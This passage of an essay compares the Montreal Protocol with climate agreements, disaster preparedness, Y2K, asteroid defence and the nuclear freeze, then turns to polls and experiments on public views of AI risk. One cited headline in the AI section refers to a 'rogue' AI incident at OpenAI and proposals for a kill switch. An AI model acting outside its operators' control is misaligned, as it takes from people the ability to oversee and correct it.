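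Sunstein's explanation fits the United States better than the treaty as a whole. It doesn't explain why India joined, or why American officials were already pressing for deep cuts before the analysis was complete. The low cost also needs explaining, because industry had warned of much higher costs. Substitutes became cheap partly because companies expected the law to require them.

Barrett puts more weight on the treaty's design, especially the trade restrictions. Without them, a factory could have moved to a country outside the treaty and sold CFCs back to the members. The restrictions threatened any country that stayed out with losing access to most of the world's CFC market, and possibly to buyers for products that contained CFCs. Members rarely had to carry out this threat because nearly every country joined. That is what should happen if the threat worked, but it also makes the threat's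 effect hard to measure.

The evidence for payments is clearer. China and India, which hoped to put refrigerators in hundreds of millions of homes, refused to sign the treaty in 1987. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after rich countries had agreed in London to pay the extra cost of switching. An executive committee manages the fund for these payments, according to WMO's *Expanding the Watch*, and UN agencies and the World Bank carry out its projects. In November 2026, the treaty's members agreed on a budget of $695 million for 2027 to 2029, of which $335 million was left over from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

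Edward Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) gives more credit to expert assessment. Until the mid-1980s, each side could cite a national report that suited it. A large international assessment led by NASA and completed in early 1986 made this much harder, because scientists from many countries agreed that continued growth in CFCs would eventually cause serious ozone losses. After 1987, panels set up under the treaty reported on what could replace CFCs. The panels were made up of engineers, many from companies that used the chemicals, and they kept finding that industry could move faster than governments had assumed. AT&T, for instance, discovered that a solvent made from orange peel could clean some of its circuit boards. Governments tightened the limits, which gave companies a reason to look for more substitutes, and the next panel could report further progress.

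The engineers provided information about the cost of the remedy, which campaigners seldom emphasise, rather than about the size of the danger. Parson's explanation is the best account of why the treaty got stronger over time. It is weaker on why the treaty began, because governments set up an equally impressive body to assess climate science in 1988 but achieved much less.

Benedick stresses diplomacy. Informal workshops in 1986 let officials, scientists and companies discuss the problem before they had to take positions. Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian scientist who ran the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), pushed governments towards a compromise. American diplomats worked with West Germany to weaken British and French resistance within the European Community. Benedick had an obvious interest in emphasising the role of negotiators, but skilled diplomacy probably did affect the timing and size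 of the first cuts. It probably could not have produced a treaty against the interests of the main powers, and later climate negotiators, some just as able, did not manage to do so.

A more cynical explanation, a version of which James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in *There's Money in the Air* (1997), is that DuPont wanted the ban because it would profit from selling the substitutes. These were more expensive and harder to make than CFCs, so fewer companies could compete to sell them. But if DuPont had expected large profits from substitutes from the start, it would not have neglected its research for five years or resisted a phase-out until March 1988. Profit can still explain both its resistance and its later support, because nobody would buy an expensive substitute while cheap CFCs remained legal. DuPont had reason to oppose regulation for as long as it could hope to prevent it,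 and then to want the same rules for every competitor in the world.

These explanations mostly account for different parts of what happened. The costs and benefits explain why the United States took the lead, the fund and the trade rules help explain why everyone else followed, and the expert panels explain why the cuts went so far. Because the treaty happened only once, nobody can test whether it would have failed without any one of these conditions.

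### The ozone layer in 2026

Countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances the treaty controls, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The last full UN scientific assessment, published in 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica. The next assessment was due at the end of 2026, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

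The ozone layer is recovering so slowly that year-to-year changes can obscure the trend. The 2025 hole was among the smaller ones of recent decades, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years. In its November report, NOAA (2026) attributed the 2026 hole's size to unusually strong polar winds and estimated that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger at the chlorine and bromine levels of 2000.

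Some of the remaining problems come from gaps in the rules. Reimann (2026) explains that the treaty does not restrict ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use to make other products, on the assumption that little of them escapes. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that rising emissions from this use, together with debris from spacecraft, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade. Air measurements also show more HFC-23, a very powerful greenhouse gas, than governments' reports can account for. Countries responded in November 2026 by encouraging one another to share data voluntarily. Some members may therefore still be able to cheat, even though nearly all have stayed in the treaty.

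### Climate agreements since 1988

Climate change reached the political agenda nine months after the Montreal Protocol was signed. In June 1988, during a severe heatwave and drought in the United States, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that global warming had begun. A conference in Toronto called for a 20 per cent cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. Governments created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that year to assess the science, and they had the Montreal Protocol as a recent model for a treaty.

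Climate diplomats copied part of the ozone approach. Like the Vienna Convention, the UN climate convention of 1992 set a general aim and left specific cuts to a later protocol. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required rich countries to cut emissions to about 5 per cent below their 1990 level by 2008 to 2012, and required no cuts from developing countries. Before the final negotiations, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any agreement of that kind, and the United States never ratified the protocol. Canada did, but withdrew in 2011 when it was on course to miss its target by a wide margin.

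The Kyoto Protocol penalized a country that missed its emissions target by requiring a larger cut in the next period. A country could avoid the penalty by refusing a target for that period or by leaving the protocol. The protocol did not restrict trade with countries that stayed out.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced negotiated targets with pledges that each country chooses for itself. Countries should make stronger pledges every five years, but they face no penalty for weak or broken ones. Supporters hoped that governments would do more if they could see others doing more. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. When UNEP criticised American policy in 2025, the State Department replied that environmental agreements "must not place undue burdens on the US", according to The Nation's *UN warns world failing to curb global warming* (2025).

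UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report* compares the emissions cuts countries promise with those needed to limit warming. The 2026 edition put global greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 at 58.4 billion tonnes, about the same as the year before, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). The lowest-warming path UNEP considered would require an 18 per cent cut by 2030, while countries' latest pledges, if all kept, would deliver 5 to 8 per cent. The report projects warming of 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if countries keep their pledges. If they also met their promises to reach net zero, which means removing as much greenhouse gas as they emit, warming would be about 2.1°C.

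The gap between pledges and policies seemed to have narrowed since the previous edition, but mainly because UNEP no longer counted the American pledge. There has been some progress since governments signed the Paris Agreement, when the world was heading for about 4°C of warming, according to Dawn. However, Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action* attributes a third of the 0.3°C fall in warming projections between 2024 and 2025 to a change in method.

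### Who pays, who gains and who can stay out

Sunstein begins his comparison of the two treaties with American interests, citing an estimate that Kyoto would have cost the United States about $325 billion and brought it about $12 billion in benefits. Later research has put the damage from climate change much higher, and the costs of cutting emissions have fallen, so a calculation today would look less one-sided. But most of the benefit would still go to other countries. Other differences between the treaties also affect how willing countries are to join.

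| | Ozone | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | A small number of chemical companies and their customers | Nearly everyone who produces or uses fossil fuels |
| Who gains | Everyone, with large benefits to the richest countries even if they act alone | Mostly other countries and later generations |
| Cost of substitutes | Low for spray cans from the start and for most other uses within a few years | High for decades, now low for much electricity and many cars, still high for flying and steel |
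| Cost of staying out | Loss of trade in CFCs and, for poorer countries, loss of funding | Nothing under the treaties themselves |

Who pays for a phase-out also affects its politics. DuPont could give up CFCs and remain a large company, whereas an oil company that gives up oil has to become a different business. Oil and coal companies therefore had much more reason to keep fighting restrictions, and they had the support of workers, regions and whole governments.

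Poorer countries also need far more help with climate change than with ozone. The ozone fund can help them by paying to convert a limited number of factories. In 2009, rich countries promised poorer ones $100 billion a year for climate change by 2020, more than 400 times the yearly amount of the latest ozone package. By the OECD's count, they first reached that target in 2022. Governments have to defend their climate contributions to voters, while their ozone contributions are small enough to go unnoticed in the budget.

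The last row of the table has begun to change. In January 2026 the European Union started to apply a carbon charge to imports of steel, cement, aluminium and a few other goods, though importers won't pay for that year's goods until 2027. The charge is narrower than the tariff on all imports that Nordhaus proposed for his climate club, and it depends on the emissions from making a product rather than on whether the exporting country has joined a treaty. But it gives exporters a financial reason to cut emissions, which neither Kyoto nor Paris did.

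### Greenhouse gases under the ozone treaty

The Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol helps separate some of these explanations, because it applies the ozone treaty's rules to a climate problem. Companies replaced CFCs first with HCFCs, which damage ozone less, and then with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't damage it but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016, countries meeting in Kigali agreed to reduce HFCs as well. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that this will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

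Cutting HFCs doesn't prevent skin cancer, and its benefits are spread across the world, like those of cutting carbon dioxide. By Sunstein's reasoning, a country should be tempted to free ride. Yet in December 2020 President Trump, who has twice taken the US out of the Paris Agreement, signed a law to reduce HFCs. In 2022 the Senate approved the amendment by 69 votes to 27, with many Republicans in favour.

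American manufacturers, some of which made the next generation of coolants, had lobbied for the Kigali Amendment. Substitutes for HFCs were ready, and only a few industries had to change. American companies would also have lost export sales if the United States had stayed out, because members must stop trading in HFCs with non-members from 2033. The case suggests that a treaty can win support without large domestic health benefits when those conditions hold. The conditions do not make support permanent, however, and in 2025 the EPA proposed relaxing some of the domestic deadlines.

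The ozone treaty had already helped the climate a good deal, because CFCs are also strong greenhouse gases. Guus Velders and colleagues calculated in 2007 that by 2010 the treaty would have cut yearly greenhouse gas emissions by about five times the Kyoto Protocol's target.

### Did cheap solar panels do more than warnings?

If substitutes mattered so much for ozone, cheap clean energy might cut greenhouse gas emissions where decades of reports and summits did not. Warnings about these gases were prominent from 1988 onwards, but by 2024 carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 60 per cent above their 1990 level. They grew by about 2 per cent a year in the decade to 2014 and by less than 1 per cent a year in the next decade, as solar panels, wind turbines and batteries became cheap. The Nation's account of UNEP's 2025 report credits the spread of solar panels and electric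 cars in China and Europe with lowering projected warming.

The strongest evidence comes from people who bought the technology without caring about the climate. Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of solar panels in 2024, according to the energy research group Ember, largely because families and factories were tired of expensive, unreliable grid electricity. They bought the panels without a treaty requiring it or a climate campaign persuading them.

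A cheap substitute can remove the free-rider problem. If better technology lowered the cost of a cut from 10 to 2 in the example of 100 countries, each country would gain 1 by cutting, whatever the others did. All 100 would cut, and each would end with 298, compared with 290 under full cooperation at the old cost.

Solar panels have become roughly 20 per cent cheaper each time the total number ever produced has doubled. At that rate, ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase, lower the price by 89 per cent. This fall depends on early buyers who pay high prices, and everyone who buys later benefits. Early purchases are therefore a public good, and a selfish country would wait for another country to make them.

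In 2000, when solar power was still expensive, a German law guaranteed its suppliers about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for 20 years. This was several times the market price of electricity, and consumers paid for it through their bills. Chinese manufacturers expanded to supply the German market and later a large subsidised one at home. Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik estimated in 2018 that policies to expand the market accounted for about 60 per cent of the fall in the cost of solar panels since 1980. The German law named climate protection among its aims, and the Green party, then in government, had campaigned on it. This supports the reply that warnings deserve some of the credit for cheap solar power.

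Governments subsidised clean energy for several reasons besides climate warnings. Japan and the United States began large solar research programmes after the oil crisis of 1973 to reduce their dependence on imported oil. Many Germans wanted solar power because they opposed nuclear power, especially after the Chernobyl accident. The Chinese government wanted an export industry, cleaner air in its cities and less imported fuel. Concern about the climate had even less to do with the development of batteries. Sony began selling lithium-ion batteries in 1991 for portable electronics, and California introduced its first electric car rules in 1990 in response to smog. Ziegler and Trancik later estimated that lithium-ion cells became about 97 per cent cheaper between 1991 and 2018, and for much of that time the main customers were people buying phones and laptops.

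Falling prices have probably done more than warnings to reduce emissions directly. Warnings seem to have mattered most where they persuaded a few governments to spend money on an unprofitable technology that later appealed to people who had ignored the warnings. Most campaigners hope warnings will play a larger role, but this spending needed the support of far fewer people than a worldwide change of habits would have.

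Cheap substitutes also don't guarantee that people stop using what they replace. The Montreal Protocol required companies to stop making CFCs once they could replace them. No climate treaty requires anyone to stop burning coal, so a country can install solar panels and burn as much coal as before. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, more than any other country's, even though solar panels had never been cheaper. NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* attributes the rise to higher demand for electricity and a revival of coal power. Worldwide, emissions from fossil fuels also rose slightly that year, but Hindustan Times' *Emissions didn't spike in 2025* (2026) explains that total emissions stayed level partly because wildfires released less carbon than in 2024.

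## Prevention without a prior disaster: voters, Y2K, asteroids and the nuclear freeze

Governments agreed to limit CFCs before anyone could identify a person harmed by ozone loss. This counts against the view that societies act only after a disaster. It is also hard to explain if politicians respond to incentives, because when prevention works, voters see nothing happen and may not give anyone credit.

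### Votes for relief, none for preparation

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether American voters reward presidents for preparing for floods, storms and earthquakes. For each county, they compared presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending on disaster relief and preparedness in the three years before each election. Relief was money spent after a disaster, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, while preparedness was work done beforehand, such as flood control and emergency planning.

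Counties differ in too many ways to compare directly, so Healy and Malhotra compared each county with itself at other elections, adjusting for the national swing in each year and for disaster damage. When relief rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points in that county, or roughly one extra vote per $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending did not increase the party's vote share.

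Over the same period, spending shifted toward the kind that won votes. The table shows federal spending per person in the three years before each election, in 2008 dollars.

| Election | Relief | Preparedness |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 5.00 | 1.41 |
| 1992 | 7.20 | 1.00 |
| 1996 | 37.42 | 1.11 |
| 2000 | 34.50 | 1.59 |
| 2004 | 68.18 | 0.53 |

(The preparedness column leaves out grants to fire departments, which grew after 2001 mainly because of terrorism.)

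Healy and Malhotra estimated the value of preparedness spending by checking whether counties that had received more of it later suffered less damage. A 1 per cent increase in this spending over two election cycles was associated with a 0.105 per cent fall in damage in the next cycle. Nationally, the extra spending came to $6.7 million and the avoided damage to $49.4 million, so each dollar saved about $7.37. Because a flood wall keeps working after the next election, they also added the savings from later cycles, making each about a third smaller than the one before to allow for interest and wear. This brought the total to about $15 for each dollar spent.

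The standard error of that figure implies that the saving in a single cycle could be anything from about $1.60 to $13. The figure is an average over past projects, and the next dollar would probably save less because governments tend to do the most urgent work first. But even the low end of the range would justify spending more than the government did.

The voting result may reflect a preference for direct payments over public goods more than the timing of the spending. Relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals. Money for clearing debris, which also came after a disaster, won none. Almost all preparedness spending went on shared works, so the study can't show whether voters would reward a president who paid to strengthen their own roofs.

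Voters may also reward prevention if they notice it. In the late 1990s a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities up to $1 million each to prepare for disasters, and involved local businesses and residents. The change in the Democratic vote share between 1996 and 2000 was 1.9 points more favourable to the party in those counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, because the communities may have differed in other ways. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle, where the programme had reportedly helped to limit the damage.

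### Impatience or distrust?

People who refuse to pay now for a benefit in 40 years may care little about the future, or they may doubt that the benefit will ever arrive. Suppose a voter is perfectly patient and a reform promises to return twice what it costs. If she thinks there is a 5 per cent chance each year that politicians will divert the money, a benefit due in five years has a 77 per cent chance of arriving and is worth about 1.5 times its cost. A benefit due in 40 years has a 13 per cent chance and is worth about a quarter of its cost. She would support the five-year reform and oppose the 40-year one, and anyone who didn't know her reason would think she was short-sighted.

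The political scientists Jacobs and Matthews (2008), in *Does Timing Matter?*, tried to separate the two motives. They asked 1,067 American adults about a plan for small tax rises and benefit cuts to prevent much larger ones in Social Security, the public pension system. Each person read that the larger changes would otherwise come in either 5, 10 or 40 years. Support was 10 points lower on a 100-point scale among those who read 40 years than among those who read 5. *Immediate rewards or delayed gratification?*, a later survey experiment, also found only a slight preference for quicker rewards.

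Distrust seemed to account for most of the difference. Among people who thought the government wasted a lot of tax money, willingness to pay fell by 18 points as the benefit moved from 5 to 40 years away. Among those with more confidence in its spending, the delay made no detectable difference. This result needs some caution, because Jacobs and Matthews tried several measures of trust and found a clear effect for only one, on only one of their three questions about support. They surveyed more people that summer, and in the published article, *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (2012), they again attributed much of the bias towards the present to uncertainty and found little evidence of impatience.

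Later survey experiments varied who would manage the money. *Why citizens don’t like paying for public goods* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2015) reports that support for a higher petrol tax to repair roads was a third higher when local governments or the Army Corps of Engineers would manage the repairs than when Congress would. Among conservatives, support was twice as high with local governments in charge as with Congress. Keeping the tax in a separate fund for its stated purpose also raised support, but handing the decisions to unelected experts did little. Nobody in these surveys had to pay the tax. If the results hold outside surveys, a government could win support for prevention by making its promises harder to break, without frightening people or offering them a reward.

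### Paying early for pensions

Democracies differ considerably in how willing they are to invest for the long term (Jacobs, *Policy making for the long term in advanced democracies*, 2016). In *Governing for the Long Term* (2011), Jacobs used pensions to study why. He argues that a government has to overcome three obstacles to such investment: voters may punish it for the immediate cost, the distant effects are hard to predict, and organised groups would rather pass a future burden to someone else than pay to reduce it.

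The third obstacle explains a surprising contrast in Jacobs (2008), *The Politics of When*. In the mid-1980s Margaret Thatcher had a large majority and a divided opposition, so her government was secure enough to impose immediate costs. It proposed replacing part of the state pension with private savings, which would have raised many employers' costs immediately but spared them larger contributions later. Employers objected, and the government instead cut the pensions of people who would retire decades later and had no powerful ally in the cabinet.

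In the United States, by contrast, business groups could block new taxes on the rich and unions could block deep benefit cuts, so neither side could make the other pay. In 1977 both accepted what was then the largest peacetime tax rise in American history. It fell on workers and employers alike and was meant to keep Social Security solvent for about 50 years. A bad economy brought the system close to insolvency again within five years, and in 1983 Congress imposed another round of early tax rises.

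Social Security was about to run short of money both times, so someone who thinks people change only in a crisis could cite these cases as support. Canada's 1998 reform, which Jacobs also studied, fits that view less well. Its pension fund was not expected to run out until about 2015, but the federal and provincial governments raised contributions from under 6 per cent of earnings in 1996 to 9.9 per cent in 2003. They had a forecast that most people accepted, and most of the money would return to the country that paid it, an advantage that climate policy usually lacks.

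### Y2K and a deadline nobody could move

Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s saved expensive computer memory by storing years as two digits, so many systems would read 2000 as 1900. A bank's computer might miscalculate interest or reject a valid card. Robert Bemer, an American computer scientist, warned about this in the 1970s, but few managers would pay to prevent a failure 25 years away in software they expected to replace. Most of the repair work was done after 1995. The US Commerce Department estimated that American companies and governments spent about $100 billion on repairs.

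The law gave companies strong reasons to pay for Y2K repairs. In 1998 the US Securities and Exchange Commission told listed companies to disclose how ready they were, what the repairs would cost and what could go wrong. It also charged dozens of brokers with failing to report properly on their preparations. Directors who ignored the problem could expect lawsuits from shareholders and customers. Large companies sent questionnaires to their suppliers and threatened to replace those that gave poor answers.

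These pressures support the incentive position, but companies also had their own reason to act, since without repairs they would lose their billing or payroll systems. Warnings about Y2K therefore worked partly as warnings about COVID-19 did, by telling people about a danger to themselves. The fixed date also helped, because managers could dispute how much a failure would cost but not when it would happen. A manager in 1997 would also probably still be in the job when it did.

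Legal liability can't fully explain the Y2K effort. American federal agencies spent more than $8 billion, though they had no shareholders and little fear of losing customers. A congressional subcommittee published grades for their progress, and officials disliked getting failing grades. Congress limited lawsuits over Y2K failures in July 1999, but this is a poor test of whether fear of being sued was the main reason for the effort, because most large companies had nearly finished by then.

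Nobody knows how much of the Y2K spending was necessary. Few serious failures occurred, even in countries such as Italy and Russia that had done much less. The economist John Quiggin argued that much of the work was wasteful, since organisations that had done little mostly coped by fixing faults as they appeared. Defenders reply that those organisations often had fewer old computers and could use repairs that others had already paid for. Some of the danger was real. In northern England, a computer that miscalculated mothers' ages gave about 150 pregnant women wrong Down's syndrome test results.

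Many people now remember Y2K as a false alarm. A politician who had spent heavily on it could not show voters the failures the spending had prevented. Healy and Malhotra suggest that this kind of difficulty is one reason voters are indifferent to disaster preparation.

### Looking for asteroids

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez and his colleagues argued that an asteroid had wiped out the dinosaurs. In March 1989 an asteroid a few hundred metres wide passed the Earth at less than twice the distance of the Moon, and astronomers discovered it only afterwards. The following year the House of Representatives asked NASA to study how to find such objects. A panel proposed a network of telescopes in 1992, but Congress didn't pay for it.

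In July 1994, fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 struck Jupiter and left dark marks, some as large as the Earth. That same week, a House committee voted to make NASA plan a search for every large comet and asteroid that might cross the Earth's path. In 1998 NASA committed to finding 90 per cent of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide within ten years, and reached that goal only slightly late.

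The collision seems to have made a remote danger easier to imagine, though it hurt nobody. It probably hastened the search more than it caused it, since the House had asked for a study four years earlier. Astronomers had predicted the impacts more than a year in advance, so they were hardly the kind of sudden shock Birkland had in mind.

Asteroid detection was also very cheap. If an impact that would kill a billion people happens once every 500,000 years on average, the expected toll is 2,000 deaths a year, about 80 of them American. Valuing each prevented death at $10 million, eliminating the risk would be worth $800 million a year to the United States. A survey that made it possible to prevent one such impact in a hundred would be worth $8 million a year to the United States alone, about twice what NASA was spending on the search in 2009. The country therefore had little reason to wait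 for others to pay. It has covered most of the world's costs, much as Mancur Olson expected the largest member of a group to do.

No industry lost anything from asteroid defence either, and the people who build telescopes and spacecraft stood to gain. A few dozen scientists could therefore persuade Congress without defeating an organised opponent or changing anyone's habits. This is good evidence that information can be enough to prompt action when the remedy is cheap, but it is weak evidence about what happens when the remedy is expensive.

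Even a small amount of funding was hard to get. In 2005 Congress ordered NASA to find 90 per cent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020, but for years it provided only a few million dollars annually. NASA had found fewer than half by the deadline. Its annual budget for this work rose to about $40 million by 2014. Part of the increase came before February 2013, when a meteor exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia and injured more than a thousand people, so the explosion can't fully explain it.

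In September 2022 NASA's DART mission deliberately crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide that posed no danger. Dimorphos had circled a larger asteroid every 11 hours and 55 minutes, and the collision shortened this by about 33 minutes. NASA's minimum target was 73 seconds. The government spent about $325 million to test a defence against an impact that nobody expected for at least a century, although scientists and engineers also wanted the mission for other reasons.

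### The nuclear freeze

The campaign to freeze nuclear arsenals faced powerful opponents and had no easy remedy to offer. In 1980 the American researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. On 12 June 1982 as many as a million people marched in New York in support of disarmament. That autumn, voters approved the freeze in nine of the ten states that held a referendum on it. Western Europeans also held huge demonstrations against new American missiles. In 2026 a campaign about AI took the freeze as its model.

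Material incentives explain almost none of this. A marcher gave up a Saturday, and her presence made no measurable difference to her own chance of dying in a war. Information did more to mobilise people. Doctors toured the country describing what a single bomb would do to the local city, and officials in Ronald Reagan's administration alarmed many people by talking about fighting and surviving a nuclear war. Past disaster can explain part of the mobilisation, because campaigners could show photographs of Hiroshima. But those photographs were decades old, and the protests grew when people thought a new war had become more likely.

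The freeze also appealed to conditional cooperators, because the United States would freeze its arsenal only if the Soviet Union did the same. In polls, about 70 per cent of Americans supported a mutual freeze. Support was much lower when the question suggested that the Soviet Union might cheat, so public support depended on inspections to verify compliance.

The movement's effect on policy is disputed. Its direct results were poor. The House passed a non-binding freeze resolution in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149, then voted later that month to fund the new MX missile. The Senate rejected the freeze that autumn. In 1984 Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze, and the movement soon shrank.

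The historian Lawrence Wittner nevertheless gives the protesters much of the credit for the arms control that followed. The best evidence for his view concerns medium-range missiles in Europe. In November 1981, a few weeks after about 300,000 people protested in Bonn, Reagan offered to cancel the planned American missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. Some of his advisers liked the offer because it would calm Europeans and because they expected the Soviets to refuse. The Soviets did refuse, but in 1987 the two governments signed a treaty on much the same terms. Reagan also began to speak more warmly about negotiation in January 1984, as an election approached.

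Sceptics point out that the treaty came only after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, when the American movement was already past its peak. Gorbachev wanted to reduce military spending, and Reagan was himself horrified by nuclear war. Reagan's supporters add that his new weapons gave Moscow a reason to bargain, which would make the treaty an example of incentives working. The political scientist David Meyer gives a further reason for doubt, arguing that Reagan's policies created much of the movement's support and that members of Congress weakened the freeze as they adopted it.

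The protests probably did more to start negotiations than to finish them. They made it politically risky for Western leaders to appear uninterested in arms control, and they led Reagan to make an offer that Gorbachev could later accept. But the movement could not produce a Soviet leader willing to accept it, and without one, the offer might only have served to quiet the protesters.

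## Persuading the public and officials about AI risk

About as many Americans want to slow down AI as wanted a mutual nuclear freeze in the early 1980s. In 2023 the polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,001 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours stricter rules. According to Vox, 72 per cent of voters wanted to slow AI development and 8 per cent wanted to speed it up. In the autumn of 2026, a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found that 64 per cent of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the speed was about right and 8 per cent thought it was too slow (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Los Angeles Times).

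One poll asked voters what they wanted and the other asked all adults what they thought of the current speed, so the difference between 72 and 64 per cent doesn't mean that people became less worried. Fox News found that the share of voters who were extremely or very worried about AI rose by 7 points in two years, to 63 per cent in December 2025.

Voters supported much stricter rules on AI than the law imposed. In the 2023 poll, 65 per cent wanted companies to have to show that advanced models were safe before releasing them. Three years later, members of the House of Representatives were still only proposing compulsory security audits, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026).

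### Wanting caution and voting for it

One reason for the delay is that people can agree with a policy without caring much about it. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) asked registered voters how important 16 issues were to their vote in that year's congressional elections. AI came eleventh. For some of these issues, the table shows the percentage of voters who called each one very important.

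| Issue | All voters | Supporters of Republican candidates | Supporters of Democratic candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The economy | 84 | 82 | 88 |
| Healthcare | 68 | 53 | 82 |
| Artificial intelligence | 44 | 34 | 54 |
| Environment and climate policy | 41 | 15 | 66 |

AI was slightly ahead of climate policy and divided the parties much less. Another AP-NORC poll, described in the National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war*, found that about four in ten voters wanted Congress to make new AI laws a high priority, compared with eight in ten for the cost of living.

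When an issue ranks this low, even a large majority may gain a politician few votes. Suppose 70 of every 100 voters want stricter AI rules and 30 don't, but only 4 would change their vote over the issue. If those 4 split the same way as everyone else, a candidate who supports the rules gains 2.8 votes and loses 1.2, a net gain of 1.6. An opponent funded by AI companies might win more than that by advertising about food prices. If 20 voters would change their vote over AI, the net gain would be 8.

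WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac University poll in which nearly three-quarters of voters said they were more likely to vote for a candidate who supported stricter guardrails for AI. The electoral gain may be smaller than this seems to suggest, because it is easy to say "more likely" about a single issue, and a real candidate also has views on taxes and immigration.

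Voters have stronger feelings about data centers, the buildings that house AI computers. Pew Research Center found that 61 per cent disliked political leaders who supported data centers in their area, and only 8 per cent liked such leaders. Opposition to data centers could bring voters into a campaign about AI, but many of these voters object to noise and electricity use. They might be satisfied if a company built its data center in another state, which would not make its models safer.

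It is also unclear what voters would give up. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that most voters surveyed in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. But in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September survey of 2,051 adults, most people thought the country had to develop AI faster than China. They also wanted to slow AI down, though very few wanted to stop it completely. Many people apparently want both safety and the lead, and choose safety when a pollster makes them pick one. Few voters would notice the loss of that lead in their own lives. A harder question would be whether they would pay more for something or give up an AI product they use. Nearly half of the voters in the Fox News poll used AI at least once a month.

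How pollsters ask questions and report the answers matters too. Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 people in March and found that 57 per cent thought AI was moving too fast, but 44 per cent were optimistic about its future and 41 per cent pessimistic. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from a think tank generally friendly to the technology industry, criticised Blue Rose's report for burying this even split and leading with the 69 per cent who expected a superintelligent AI to be mostly harmful. Campaigners also like questions that are hard to answer "no" to. For example, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 86 per cent of likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Still, news organisations with no obvious stake in AI regulation have also found majorities for caution, so biased sponsors can't explain the overall result.

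### Headlines and a talk at Harvard

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest of the experiments on how warnings about AI affect people's beliefs. In three online studies in 2024, Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned 10,800 Americans and Britons to different groups. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Other groups read about either AI's present harms, such as biased decisions, or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

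The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If answers on such a scale have a standard deviation of about 1 point, which is common, these effects are small by Cohen's standard. On a ten-point scale in the third study, the rise of 0.31 was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

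They mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does, as critics often complain. They found no consistent sign that it does. In the second study, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, but the difference was just short of significance after the same adjustment. The third study found no drop. All groups thought present harms were more likely than existential ones. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that governments and funders might still be distracted even if individuals aren't. An agency with ten inspectors has to choose what they inspect, a trade-off people don't face when they report their worries in a survey.

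Participants answered straight after reading, so it is unknown how long the effect lasted. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants in some of the studies to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but the main article reports results only for beliefs. The petition results could have given some evidence of whether changed beliefs lead to action.

A longer, more personal argument might be more persuasive. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed people at a Harvard book event in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. He then spent about 35 minutes answering objections from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and took questions from the audience. Before and after the event, people estimated the probability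 that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad if companies could develop it largely unimpeded.

The median estimate rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but the average rose by only 6 points, from 50.5 to 56.9. The median jumped because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60 and 60–80 per cent, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the middle of its range. If five people answer 30, 50, 50, 70 and 70, the median is 50. If one person moves from 50 to 70, the median becomes 70, but the average rises by only 4 points. At Harvard, 54 of the 89 people who completed both surveys didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

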